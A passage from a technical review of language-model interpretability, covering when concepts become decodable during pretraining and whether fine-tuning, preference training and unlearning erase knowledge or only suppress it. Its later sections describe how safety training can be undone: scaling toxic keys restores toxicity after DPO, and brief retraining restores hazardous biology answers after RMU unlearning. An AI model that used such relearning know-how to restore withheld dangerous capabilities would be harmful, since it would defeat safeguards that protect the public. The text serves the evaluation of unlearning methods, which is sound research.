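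Refitting the probe at each checkpoint is therefore the safer way to find out when a concept becomes decodable, especially early in training. But the refitted probes can pick up different features at different checkpoints. Even if their results form a smooth curve, the early probes might detect only a correlate of the concept and the later ones the concept itself.

### Separating the hidden state from the readout

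The two-number model could also have begun to answer correctly without any change in its hidden state, if the readout had turned towards the concept. *Learning to Read Out* separates these possibilities. If h is the last hidden state and w is a word's row in the readout, the word's logit changes between two checkpoints by

Δ(h · w) = Δh · w + h · Δw + Δh · Δw

The first term comes from the change in the hidden state, the second from the change in the readout, and the third from the two changing together. The formula also holds for the margin if w is the difference between the two answers' rows.

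| What changes between checkpoints | Δh · w | h · Δw | Δh · Δw | Change in margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State moves from (c, 0) to (0, c); w stays at (0, 1) | c | 0 | 0 | c |
| State stays at (c, 0); w moves from (0, 1) to (1, 0) | 0 | c | 0 | c |
| State moves from (c, 0) to (0, c); w moves from (1, 0) to (0, 1) | −c | −c | 2c | 0 |

Someone who sees only the logits cannot tell the first two cases apart. In the third case, the hidden state and the readout rotate together, and the answers are right throughout.

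To measure the readout's contribution, the researchers used readout swaps, in which they kept the hidden state from one checkpoint and computed the margin with the readout from another. If a later readout gets the right answer from an early state, the state already contained the information in a form that some readout could use. A failed swap does not prove that the information was absent. In the third case above, the later readout gives the early state (c, 0) a margin of 0, although the model had the right answer at both checkpoints.

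### Subject–verb agreement in Pythia

The main experiment used the Pythia models, which were trained for 143,000 steps. The simplest test had 320 prompts such as "The keys to the cabinet", for which the model should give "are" a higher probability than "is". The researchers fitted a probe to the hidden state at the last word and tested it on nouns it had not been trained on. The probe could succeed only if that hidden state encoded whether the subject was singular or plural, and did so in a similar way for different nouns.

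The table also includes longer sentences, such as "The author that admires the senators", and a test of whether the model correctly chooses "herself" or "himself". "Best other readout" is the most accurate readout from any other checkpoint except the last, chosen on half the prompts and tested on the other half.

| Model and test | Probe before training | Probe at step 512 | Own readout at step 512 | Best other readout at step 512 | Own readout at step 2,000 |
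|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6.9B, simple agreement | 60% | 93% | 50% | 49% | 100% |
| 6.9B, agreement with more varied phrases | 43% | 95% | 49% | 48% | 90% |
| 1B, simple agreement | 45% | 97% | 50% | 49% | 100% |
| 1B, agreement with more varied phrases | 53% | 98% | 48% | 48% | 93% |
| 1B, agreement across a relative clause | 56% | 100% | 22% | 39% | 55% |
| 6.9B, "herself" or "himself" | 60% | 63% | 48% | 48% | 90% |

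In every agreement test here, the probe was nearly perfect while the model chose the correct verb form no more often than chance. For "herself" and "himself", the probe and the model improved together, so probes do not always succeed before the model does.

The researchers conclude that dates based on a model's behaviour early in training can reflect when the readout learned to express information. For agreement, this can be only part of the explanation, and the hidden states probably had to change too. If only the readout had needed to change, a slightly later readout should have produced the right answers from the step-512 states, but none of the intermediate readouts did.

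The scoring also matters here. The study counts how often the margin has the right sign, so a constant bias towards "is" could hide the concept, as the bias towards YES did in the h2 + 5 network. Suppose that

margin for "are" over "is" = a × c − 3

and that a grows steadily from zero. Without noise, a probe is perfect as soon as a is above zero, but the model chooses "is" every time until a passes 3. Its accuracy then jumps from 50% to 100%. During the delay the verdict is miscalibrated, in the sense used earlier for the logic task. The AUC of the margins at each checkpoint would show how much of the delay in Pythia is of this kind.

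The 22% in the table suggests that the output scores did contain some of the information. Half the subjects were singular and half plural, so a constant preference for one verb form would have scored 50%. At 22%, the margins depended on the sentence but usually favored the wrong verb form. The model may have been matching the verb to the nearer noun.

### When the readout changes

The researchers fitted a crosscoder to the readout's weights to find when the readout itself develops. A crosscoder is a sparse autoencoder shared between several checkpoints, so each feature keeps its identity while its direction and strength can change. They looked for the period when the features changed in several ways at once, such as rotating and growing.

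In all three Pythia models studied, the readout changed most between steps 512 and about 1,600 (0.4–1.1% of the way through training) when measured with the crosscoder, and slightly earlier when measured without it. In OLMo-2-7B, the readout changed most 1–3% of the way through the main training stage, but that peak was not statistically distinguishable from chance.

The readout was also becoming more organised. The researchers trained probes on its rows to recognise 35 categories of word, such as nouns for animals. In the smallest Pythia model, the median balanced accuracy rose from 50% before training to 87% at the end. For 33 of the 35 categories, the largest gain came between steps 128 and 1,000.

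A readout from later in training sometimes predicted the next word from an early checkpoint's hidden states better than that checkpoint's own readout did. On Wikipedia text in nine languages, replacing Pythia-1B's readout at step 256 with the one from step 1,000 lowered the loss by 1.50 nats per token. But only 2.3% of that text was in English, the language Pythia had mostly trained on. On the English part, the same replacement raised the loss by 0.73 nats, and the best readout, from step 512, lowered it by only 0.05. The large average gain therefore comes mostly from languages that the model had rarely seen.

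Swapping in the fully trained readout also helped with agreement. On Pythia-1B's hidden states from step 1,000, the readout from that step was right 80.0% of the time and the final readout 92.5%. But readouts from distant checkpoints may use different coordinates, so the researchers rotated the final readout to match the step-1,000 readout as closely as possible. Its accuracy then fell to 56.6%, well below the step-1,000 readout's.

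The final readout's advantage therefore depended on its exact orientation. If the hidden states and readout had mostly rotated together since step 1,000, the rotated version would be the fairer comparison, and the final readout would show no advantage. However, the researchers chose the rotation to fit the whole vocabulary, so it could easily have disturbed the small difference between "are" and "is". The original swap still shows that the early states contain something a readout can use, but not that the model's own readout was simply less developed than the final one.

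### Changing how fast the readout learns

The swaps do not change the training process. The researchers also trained four small models of 31 million parameters, with the same starting weights and the same data in the same order. Three differed only in the readout's learning rate, which sets how far its weights move at each step. One used a quarter of the usual rate, one used the usual rate, and one used four times the usual rate. The fourth model used the usual rate with a shorter warmup, the initial period in which the learning rate rises.

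Raising the readout's learning rate made its features peak earlier, at a median of step 128 at the slowest rate, 64 at the middle rate and 32 at the fastest. It also narrowed the early gap between a probe and the model's answers. This gap closed by step 1,024 at the two faster rates and by step 2,048 at the slowest. At the slowest rate, replacing the step-256 checkpoint's readout with the one from step 512 lowered the loss by 0.91 nats, and this gain passed the rotation test that the agreement result had failed. At the fastest rate, each checkpoint worked best with its own readout.

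This is the best evidence in the study that a slow readout can delay expression, because the researchers changed the readout's learning rate and observed the effect. It doesn't isolate the readout completely, since a faster readout also changes the training signal that reaches the other layers, and therefore the hidden states. Each condition had only one run. The readout held about 42% of these models' parameters, compared with about 10% in Pythia-1B, so its learning rate may matter less in larger models.

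The concept was also much simpler than agreement. The probe predicted which of four frequency classes, from common to rare, the next word would belong to, and the researchers checked whether the model's top word fell in the right class. From step 2,048 on, the model picked the right class more often than the probe did, so the probe was missing some of the information in the hidden states.

The delay can mislead anyone who compares training methods early in training. After 0.27 billion tokens, the model with the fastest readout had a loss 1.20 nats lower than that of the model with the usual rate. When the runs ended at 10 billion tokens, the losses of all four models were within 0.06 nats of one another.

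### Concept Energy

Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026), in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, looked for an earlier sign of learning in the training loss. At each position in a text, the gradient g describes how the next-token loss would respond to small changes in the hidden state. They measured how much of this gradient lies along the directions that a probe uses for a concept:

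share = sum of |part of g along the concept's directions|² / sum of |g|²

With k directions in a state of d entries, random directions would capture a share of k/d on average. The researchers therefore defined

engagement = log₂(share / (k/d))

Concept Energy = engagement for the real probe − engagement for a control probe

The control probe learns random labels, as in Hewitt and Liang's control tasks. Suppose a state has 1,024 entries and each probe uses one direction. If the real probe's direction captures 4/1,024 of the squared gradient, its engagement is 2. If the control's direction captures 2/1,024, its engagement is 1. The Concept Energy is then 1, which means the real direction captures twice the control's share.

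Wang and colleagues measured this for 12 concepts at 19 checkpoints of Pythia-410M and Pythia-1B. Five concepts were word statistics, such as how common a token is, four were grammatical, and three concerned meaning, such as whether a name refers to a person or a place. The researchers refitted the probes at every checkpoint to follow each concept as it moved. They compared the first clear peak in Concept Energy with the steepest rise in decodability, averaged over layers. Successive checkpoints were about a factor of two apart, and they treated two events as simultaneous if they were less than half an interval apart.

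The energy peak came first for 11 of the 12 concepts in the smaller model and 9 of 12 in the larger one. The result depends heavily on what counts as the event:

| Event in the Concept Energy curve | Pythia-410M: earlier / same / later | Pythia-1B: earlier / same / later |
|---|---|---|
| First clear peak | 11 / 1 / 0 | 9 / 2 / 1 |
| Highest point | 8 / 2 / 2 | 7 / 3 / 2 |
| Half of the total energy reached | 4 / 5 / 3 | 4 / 5 / 3 |

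About 45% of the curves for individual layers had more than one peak, and choosing the first favours an early date. The researchers chose it because their hypothesis concerns when the loss first engages with a concept. That is reasonable, but the last row shows that most of the energy does not generally come before the concept becomes decodable.

For two of the concepts, the distance between grammatically linked words and a word's depth in the sentence structure, the real probes never did better than the control probes. This may be because random labels were easier to memorise, but it is hard to date when a concept became decodable if the probe never beats its control. Without these two, the energy peak came first for 9 of 10 concepts in the smaller model and 8 of 10 in the larger.

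For subject–verb agreement in Pythia-410M, decodability rose fastest at about step 297 and energy first peaked at about step 357, close enough to count as simultaneous. Behaviour improved fastest later, between steps 1,000 and 2,000. This supports the order found in *Learning to Read Out*, which used a different model and different sentences. But a classifier given only the last word before the verb correctly predicted whether the verb was singular or plural 84.7% of the time. The probe reached 93% after about 1,000 steps, so its steepest rise may partly reflect information from that one word.

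A concept can also fade from the output while remaining decodable, as word frequency did. Early in training, the models' predictions came to resemble the overall frequencies of words, most closely at step 256 in the smaller model and step 128 in the larger. The predictions then moved away from those frequencies as the models learned to use context, but probes could still decode how common a word was.

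Concept Energy shows where the loss is sensitive, but Wang and colleagues warn against citing it as evidence that a model uses a concept. A concept's directions may carry other information that affects the loss. Once a model handles a concept well, most of its remaining errors have other causes, so the concept's share of the gradient can fall even though the model still depends on it.

### Following features across checkpoints

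Probes require a researcher to choose the concepts in advance. Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, instead trained crosscoders on the hidden states of several checkpoints at once, then examined what activated the features. In the two-number example, a crosscoder could represent plurality as one feature whose direction is (1, 0) at the first checkpoint and (0, 1) at the second. This would show that the same feature had changed direction, which would be much harder to see with a separate sparse autoencoder for each checkpoint.

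The researchers trained crosscoders on the middle layers of three models with about a billion parameters each: Pythia, OLMo and BLOOM. For each feature at each checkpoint, they estimated how much setting the feature to zero would reduce the model's preference for the correct verb. They then divided each effect by the feature's total across all checkpoints, ignoring signs. A feature with effects of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.2 would get scores of 0.25, 0.25 and 0.5.

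In Pythia, accuracy on subject–verb agreement rose from about 50% to over 90% between 128 million and 4 billion training tokens, or roughly steps 60 to 2,000. After 1 billion tokens, the important features included detectors for particular word fragments, such as "-ans". A feature that responded to plural nouns for people mattered mainly from 4 billion tokens on. A detector for prepositions got 99% of its score from the 286-billion-token checkpoint, long after accuracy had levelled off.

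A model may therefore settle on a method at a different time from when its behaviour improves. In BLOOM, a multilingual model, several early features worked in only one language. At the last checkpoint, more of the important features were shared between languages, although accuracy was similar at the previous checkpoint.

A crosscoder cannot detect a feature that appears and disappears between two of the checkpoints it compares, which Bayazit and colleagues chose by looking for jumps in accuracy and in the hidden states. They labelled the features by hand, and those from very early checkpoints were often hard to interpret. They also estimated the features' effects from gradients, which they acknowledge does not guarantee a causal relationship.

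### Dating when a model uses information

Intervening on a model at each checkpoint directly tests whether it uses a concept at that point in training. In *CausalGym*, Arora, Jurafsky and Potts (2024) swapped hidden states along a single direction in Pythia-1B. In one task, the sentence "No athlete that loved the ministers has landed" can continue with "any", but the same sentence beginning with "The" should continue with "some". They repeated the swap at every layer and at several positions in the sentence to see where the information about "No" affected the next word.

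At training step 1,000, swaps worked at the word "No" itself and near the end of the sentence. By step 2,000, they also worked in the middle layers at "has", and by step 3,000 at "that". The model seems to have first carried the information directly to the end and later added intermediate stages. On a second task, which required the model to leave a gap after a question word, swaps first worked at one set of positions at step 2,000 and then at another set, at the main verb, after step 10,000.

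Arora and colleagues conclude that the model learned these mechanisms in discrete stages. Their maps support an order of events but can't show how sudden each change was, because the checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart. A position that became important gradually over 900 steps would look the same as one that became important suddenly.

Distributed alignment search (DAS) found some effect even before training, when the model could not have learned any mechanism. To measure this problem, the researchers replaced the correct next words with arbitrary ones, "dog" and "give". Averaged over 29 tasks in Pythia-1B, DAS scored 10.7 for causal effect and a probe's direction scored 3.7. Subtracting the scores on the arbitrary words left 3.3 for DAS and 4.2 for the probe. DAS found larger effects mainly because it was better at forcing an output, so the first effect it finds is a poor guide to when learning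 began. The two methods largely agreed about where in the sentence the information mattered, so the order of the stages is more reliable than any single date.

### How precisely a probe can date learning

Many probes score well above chance on untrained networks. Before Pythia-6.9B was trained, a probe could predict which of two numbers in a prompt was larger with 86% accuracy. The network had not learned to compare numbers, but its hidden states reflected which tokens were in the prompt, and the probe could learn a value for each number because the same numbers appeared in its training and test sets. By the end of pretraining, the probe reached 100%, while the model's own readout chose the larger number only 63% of the time. *Learning to Read Out* does not treat this gap as evidence that the model represents the comparison. Dating what a model learns therefore requires a probe at step zero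 as the baseline for measuring progress.

Once a probe's accuracy is near its maximum, it can't show much further improvement in the encoding. The probe for agreement in Pythia-1B was close to its ceiling at step 512, but the encoding may have kept getting stronger or easier for the readout to use. Log loss or the size of the margin can reveal such changes. A ceiling can also exaggerate how far the probe leads the model's output. If an easy test and a hard test both depend on one steadily improving ability, scores on the easy test will reach their maximum first. Probes usually have the easier task, because they choose between a few options, whereas a model must rank its answer within a whole vocabulary. Even at the end of training, Pythia-6.9B gave the right verb a higher probability than the wrong one in 75% of sentences with a certain type of relative clause, but the right verb was never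 its top prediction.

The spacing between checkpoints limits how precisely learning can be dated. For simple agreement in Pythia-6.9B, the probe was nearly perfect at step 512 and the model's own answers had improved by step 1,000, the next checkpoint in that comparison, so the true lead could be anywhere from a few steps to several hundred. Including or excluding early checkpoints can also change how development looks. In a crosscoder fitted to Pythia-1B's readout from all 32 checkpoints, 24% of features seemed to peak early and then decay, compared with only 0.02% when checkpoints before step 256 were left out.

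The choice of event used to date learning can affect the result as much as the data does. A researcher might use the first score above a threshold, the steepest rise in the score, or the point at which the score reaches 97% of its maximum. These definitions can put the same two curves in different orders, as the counts for Concept Energy show. The 97% definition can also give a meaningless date. On one of Liu and colleagues' reasoning tests, RoBERTa scored best before training, so this definition would date learning to step zero even though the model got worse at the task. Claims about the order of learning would be much easier to trust if researchers chose a definition before looking at the curves and reported how the order changes under other definitions.

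Even a reliable order does not establish that the earlier change caused the later one. A model may encode plurality in one way at step 512 and base its later answers on a separate encoding that develops afterwards. The early encoding and the later correct answers could also both result from a third change, such as attention heads learning to carry information from the subject to the end of the phrase. Researchers could test for a causal link by continually erasing the early encoding during training and checking whether correct answers arrive later than in an otherwise identical run. The experiments on the 31-million-parameter models come closest to this test, but they changed how fast the readout learned and did not establish whether the early encoding was necessary.

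## What fine-tuning changes, the concept or its expression

After pretraining, developers fine-tune language models to follow instructions, avoid abusive language or withhold dangerous information. When a model stops giving a certain kind of answer, it may have lost the underlying concept or only stopped expressing it. The difference matters most when outsiders can download the weights, because they can train the model again and may restore the old answers.

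### Three ways to lose an answer

Suppose a hidden state has two entries, (n, c), where c is 1 for a plural subject and −1 for a singular one, and n is randomly 1 or −1. Before fine-tuning, the margin equals the second entry, so every answer is right. Fine-tuning could reduce the answers to chance by erasing the concept, disconnecting it from the output, or moving it to where neither the readout nor the old probe would detect it. In the table, m is another random value.

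| Effect of fine-tuning | Hidden state | Margin | Old probe | Refitted probe | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (n, c) | second entry | perfect | perfect | perfect |
| Concept erased | (n, m) | second entry | chance | chance | chance |
| Concept disconnected | (n, c) | first entry | perfect | perfect | chance |
| Concept re-encoded | (c, n) | second entry | chance | perfect | chance |

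Researchers can distinguish the three cases by using both the old probe, kept frozen, and a refitted one. With the frozen probe alone, they could not distinguish a concept that has moved from one that has been erased, as is also true for checkpoints during pretraining.

In a real network, the refitted probe also needs the usual baseline, a probe on a network that never learned the concept. Probes can also miss facts that the weights still store. The question "When was the World Health Organization founded?" does not contain the year, so the network has to retrieve it from its weights. If fine-tuning blocks the retrieval at an early layer, the year may be missing from every hidden state, and every probe will fail. To test for such facts, researchers usually train the model again and check whether it recovers them.

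### Fine-tuning as a thin layer

Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, studied small transformers whose abilities they knew in advance. In one experiment, a model learned during pretraining to count how often a letter occurs in a string. Of its counting examples, 99.9% were about "a" and 0.1% about "b". They then fine-tuned it to count "b" in strings that always contained exactly one more "b" than "a", so the model could solve the new task by counting "a" and adding one. They call such a small addition to an existing ability a wrapper.

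The fine-tuned model soon stopped giving the right count for "a", but three tests suggested that it could still compute it:

- Linear probes recovered the count of "a" from the hidden states. Their accuracy dropped only at the higher of two fine-tuning learning rates, a tenth of the pretraining rate.
- At the lower rate, deleting just 5 to 15 neurons restored the model's ability to count "a" and made it worse at the new task.
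- When the researchers trained the model to count "a" again, it needed about 3,000 steps. A comparison model that had not started out counting "a" needed about 4,500, and a higher learning rate. Models that had seen more of "b" in pretraining recovered in 100 to 1,000 steps.

The deletions are the most convincing evidence, because removing a few neurons could hardly teach a model to count. But the experiment's design also made this outcome likely, since the new task rewarded the model for keeping the old ability.

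In a second experiment, Jain and colleagues trained models to write short children's stories, some with a plot twist, and then fine-tuned them to stop writing twists. After one version of this fine-tuning, 12% of the stories had a twist, the same share as for a model that had never seen one. The researchers then trained both models to write twists. After 30 steps, the fine-tuned model included a twist in 56% of its stories and the other model in 31%. Nearly all the published percentages are multiples of one sixteenth, so each may come from only 16 stories, which would make this a difference between nine stories and five. The training loss is firmer evidence. The fine-tuned models' loss on stories with twists fell within 30 to 300 steps to a level that the comparison models never reached.

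### Preference training and toxic language

In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) examined a different kind of fine-tuning, direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of texts to make the preferred one more likely than the other. After they applied DPO to GPT-2 Medium with pairs of toxic and harmless continuations, the average toxicity score of its output on provocative prompts, measured automatically, fell from 0.453 to 0.208.

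To find out how this happened, they looked at the MLP layers. If x is the state entering such a layer, its output is

σ(k₁ · x) v₁ + σ(k₂ · x) v₂ + …

Each key vector k measures how well x matches a pattern, and the layer adds the corresponding value vector v in proportion to the match. The function σ turns negative matches into values near zero. Lee and colleagues used a toxicity probe to find value vectors that promote insults and swear words.

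DPO left these vectors almost unchanged. Instead, tiny changes across many earlier layers added up to a shift in the hidden states, which then matched the toxic keys less well. Multiplying seven of the keys by ten raised toxicity to 0.458, about its original level. This multiplication cannot turn a negative match into a positive one (apart from the effect of a constant that each unit adds), so DPO must have weakened many of the matches without eliminating them.

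Amplifying vectors that promote swear words is a form of steering, so the edit alone is weak evidence that DPO left the ability in place. The unchanged weights are better evidence. Because the hidden states had shifted, a probe that measured how strongly they pointed in the toxic direction could have wrongly suggested that the ability was gone.

Jain and colleagues' wrappers were usually confined to a few neurons, whereas Lee and colleagues found a change spread over many layers. Lee and colleagues suggest this may be because DPO penalises a model for departing too far from its original predictions, and ordinary fine-tuning does not.

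### Unlearning tests

Unlearning is fine-tuning that aims to remove particular knowledge. *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (Deeb and Roger, 2024) sets a strict standard for it. A method has removed the fact that the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 only if, apart from random variation, it would have produced the same weights had the true year been 1949. In the mutual information notation used earlier, this means I(weights after unlearning; answer) = 0.

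They could not measure this directly, so they designed a test around facts that do not help anyone guess one another, such as the years of unrelated events:

1. Divide the facts into five groups of 157.
2. Apply the unlearning method to all five groups.
3. Retrain the model on four groups and test it on the fifth.

Retraining may undo a general habit of withholding such facts, but it should not teach the model the fifth group. Deeb and Roger define

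recovery rate = accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining / accuracy of the original model after the same retraining

They tested three methods, mainly on Llama 3 8B. One lowers the probability of the unwanted text, another trains the model on false answers, and the third, RMU (representation misdirection for unlearning), disturbs the model's hidden states when it processes text on unwanted subjects. For facts learned in pretraining, the recovery rate was at least 88% with every method, as long as the method had not badly damaged the model's other knowledge.

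The recovery rate includes lucky guesses. If the original model scored 75% on four-option questions, a recovery rate of 88% would mean an accuracy of 66%. Subtracting the 25% expected by chance from both scores leaves 41 of 50 points, or 82%, so the model would still have recovered most of the knowledge.

The results differed for invented people's birth years, which the researchers had taught the model by fine-tuning. Recovery was again high after RMU, but below 35% after the other two methods. A model that had never learned the birth years reached at most 31.2% after the same retraining, so those two methods left little detectable trace of them. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning stores information more superficially than pretraining does, which would fit Jain and colleagues' findings. Tests that use only invented facts may therefore overstate how well unlearning works.

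Some later unlearning methods allow less recovery. *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) retrained an unlearned model on two of five topics and tested it on the other three. The model answered 3 of 60 questions correctly after 200 steps and 9 of 60 after 1,000. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) used Deeb and Roger's test on pairs of models that had forgotten equally much before retraining, and a newer method consistently led to less recovery. But low recovery does not prove that the knowledge was removed, because a method could hide each fact separately, so that recovering some does not expose the rest.

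### From training data to answers

All these studies infer what a model once knew from its earlier behaviour. In *LUMOS*, Ye, Kim and colleagues (2026) checked the training data directly. They used OLMo 2 models, whose training text is public, and wrote multiple-choice questions about people, places and other entities mentioned in it. Each rare entity appeared exactly once in that text.

The paper's headline result is that the 7-billion-parameter model encodes rare facts "with high separability (84%)" but answers only 54% of the questions correctly. These figures are not comparable, because the 84% is the average score a probe gave to correct answers. A probe that scored every answer 0.84, right or wrong, would achieve the same figure. A fairer comparison uses another of the paper's measures, Azaria and Mitchell's truth classifier, which scores all four options and picks the highest.

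| Share of questions answered correctly (%) | 7B | 13B | 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare entities, model's answers | 53.6 | 60.9 | 68.2 |
| Rare entities, classifier on hidden states | 75.7 | 77.5 | 79.4 |
| Common entities, model's answers | 86.5 | 87.7 | 92.2 |
| Common entities, classifier on hidden states | 90.8 | 91.3 | 93.0 |

Ye and colleagues report that, on this measure, a gap remains for rare facts and narrows in larger models. However, the classifier makes one fixed choice, while the model's accuracy is an average over 11 answers, ten of them sampled at random. Sampling lowers accuracy when a model is unsure.

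Questions about events after the models' training data ended serve as a control. On two sets of such questions, the classifier beat the 7B model's answers by 13 and 20 points. On questions from the training data, it led by 13 points for web text and by almost nothing for academic text. Some later events may be guessable from earlier knowledge, but a classifier whose lead is at least as large on events the model never read about must be detecting something besides stored facts, such as which options sound plausible. *LUMOS* is therefore weaker evidence of unexpressed knowledge than it first appears.

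*LUMOS* also compares the same models before and after reinforcement learning. On school maths problems that were not in the training data, this training raised the 32B model's accuracy from 75.6% to 87.6% with one attempt per problem. With eight attempts, the two versions solved almost the same share, 96.3% and 96.5%. Reinforcement learning had mostly made the model more likely to produce solutions that it could already find.

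With eight attempts, the earlier version of the 7B model still had a much lower success rate than the version trained with reinforcement learning, 69.1% against 94.3%. Ye and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning builds new reasoning ability in smaller models. But the earlier version's success rate was still rising fast, up from 49.8% with four attempts, so more attempts might have closed much of the gap.

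### What remains in hidden states after unlearning

*Do LLMs Really Forget?* (Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) proves that outputs alone cannot show that a model has erased a concept. As in the earlier network with margin h1, the last hidden state can contain a concept that has no effect on the output. In a model with a whole vocabulary, this happens when moving the state in the concept's direction adds the same amount to every word's logit. If the amounts differ from a constant by at most ε, the output's information about the concept is at most ε² times the variance of the concept's signal along that direction.

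*Forgetting by Rewriting* (2026) gives a simpler example for image classifiers. If the readout can never choose the class "cat", accuracy on cats is zero, but every hidden state stays the same. Real training can also change both the concept and its expression. *Hidden not Deleted* (2026) found that, in small artificial networks, training the other outputs can also weaken a suppressed feature.

Reisizadeh and colleagues examined what real unlearning leaves behind by training a new readout for each layer on some of the "forgotten" questions and testing it on others. One question was about the year of a party described in a news article. After each of three unlearning methods, the model gave a wrong year, but the new readout at layer 28 of a Llama 2 model produced the right one, 2005.

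RMU is the most interesting case because it changes hidden states directly. Earlier linear probes, which only selected among the options of a multiple-choice question, recovered little after RMU, but the new readouts recovered a great deal. This looks like the third possibility, a concept that survives in a form the earlier probes did not detect. That interpretation would be more certain if the same readouts failed on a model that had never learned the facts.

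In *Erased, but Not Gone* (2026), four unlearning methods reduced image classifiers' accuracy on one class to about zero, but refitted linear probes still recognised 70–83% of the images in that class. *An Illusion of Unlearning?* (2026) found that probes also had substantial accuracy on networks that had never been trained on the class. Features that a network learned from dogs and horses, for example, can help a probe recognise cats. Probe accuracy after unlearning should therefore be compared with probe accuracy on a network that never saw the class in training.

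Some methods try to remove the remaining information by training the model until a probe fails. *Digital Metabolism* (2026) reports that this lowered a probe's accuracy on selected facts from 93.3% to 6.7% (chance), but notes that the facts may persist in other layers or in a non-linear form. Training against a probe can make the probe unreliable, because the network can learn to make it fail without losing the concept.

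### Why fast relearning is weak evidence

Researchers often treat quick relearning as a sign that a model never lost the knowledge. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (Feng, Xu and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment by Łucki and colleagues in which a model scored 29.9% on hazardous biology questions after unlearning with RMU. Training on five examples from outside the material RMU targeted raised the score to 62.4%, close to the original 64.4%. Five examples could hardly have taught the model the answers to more than a thousand questions, so it had almost certainly retained the knowledge.

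The inference is less secure when retraining uses more data. Feng and colleagues trained Phi-1.5, a small model, on between 100 and 500 questions about invented authors who appeared in no text when the model was made. Its accuracy also rose on questions it had not trained on. Since the answers to those questions had never been in its training data, it must have picked up regularities in how the questions were written. *Source-Free Class Relearning* (2026) similarly reports that image classifiers not previously trained on a class reached accuracies as high as 89% on it after a relearning procedure.

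The form of the retraining data also affects how much a model recovers. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) found that retraining on sentences with the same structure as the forgotten ones restored more of the forgotten material than retraining on sentences about the same topic. Measured recovery can also depend on how a test scores answers. Feng and colleagues found that retrained models regained their accuracy when they had to pick an option's letter, but some did not when the test compared the probabilities of the full answers.

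Slow relearning is just as hard to interpret. According to *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026), some models recover little because unlearning has badly damaged them overall. *DETER* (2026) found that actively suppressing a subject during pretraining more than doubled a model's resistance to learning it later, compared with filtering the subject out of the data. Because a model can learn a subject more slowly than one that has barely encountered it, relearning speed doesn't measure stored knowledge alone.

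The remedy is to retrain a control model that has had the same experience except for the knowledge in question. Zhou (2026), in *Binding-Specific Relearning Savings for Test-Time Continual Learning*, did this with invented facts and a 1.5-billion-parameter model. Some copies of the model learned the correct fact. Control copies saw the same names and answers equally often, but never the link between them. Other copies learned a wrong answer to the same question. All of them then trained on thousands of unrelated new facts, which made them partly forget the old ones, before Zhou retrained them on the correct facts and calculated

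savings = rise in log-odds after learning the fact − rise in log-odds for the control

Here log-odds means log(p / (1 − p)), where p is the probability of the correct answer among eight options. The savings averaged 0.177 over the first 16 retraining steps and were positive in all three runs. Learning a wrong answer gave no advantage over the control, so practice with the question does not explain the result. The models needed about 18% fewer updates to restore a fact than to learn one they had never seen. But the models had only partly forgotten, and the correct answer was still more likely in the copies that had learned it, so Zhou's experiment does not show what happens when a fact has disappeared completely from the output.

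*Lost but not erased* (2026) found an effect of similar size in speech models that learned German, switched to another language, and then learned German again. They reached 70% accuracy in 14.3% fewer steps than models with no previous German. The advantage disappeared when the researchers replaced the earliest layers, which suggests that those layers had kept a trace of the original German training.

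In both experiments, a model with no memory of the material learned it almost as fast as the other models, so relearning time alone would have greatly exaggerated how much those models had retained. The same control is much harder to apply to facts from pretraining, because it requires training a second large model from scratch on data without those facts.
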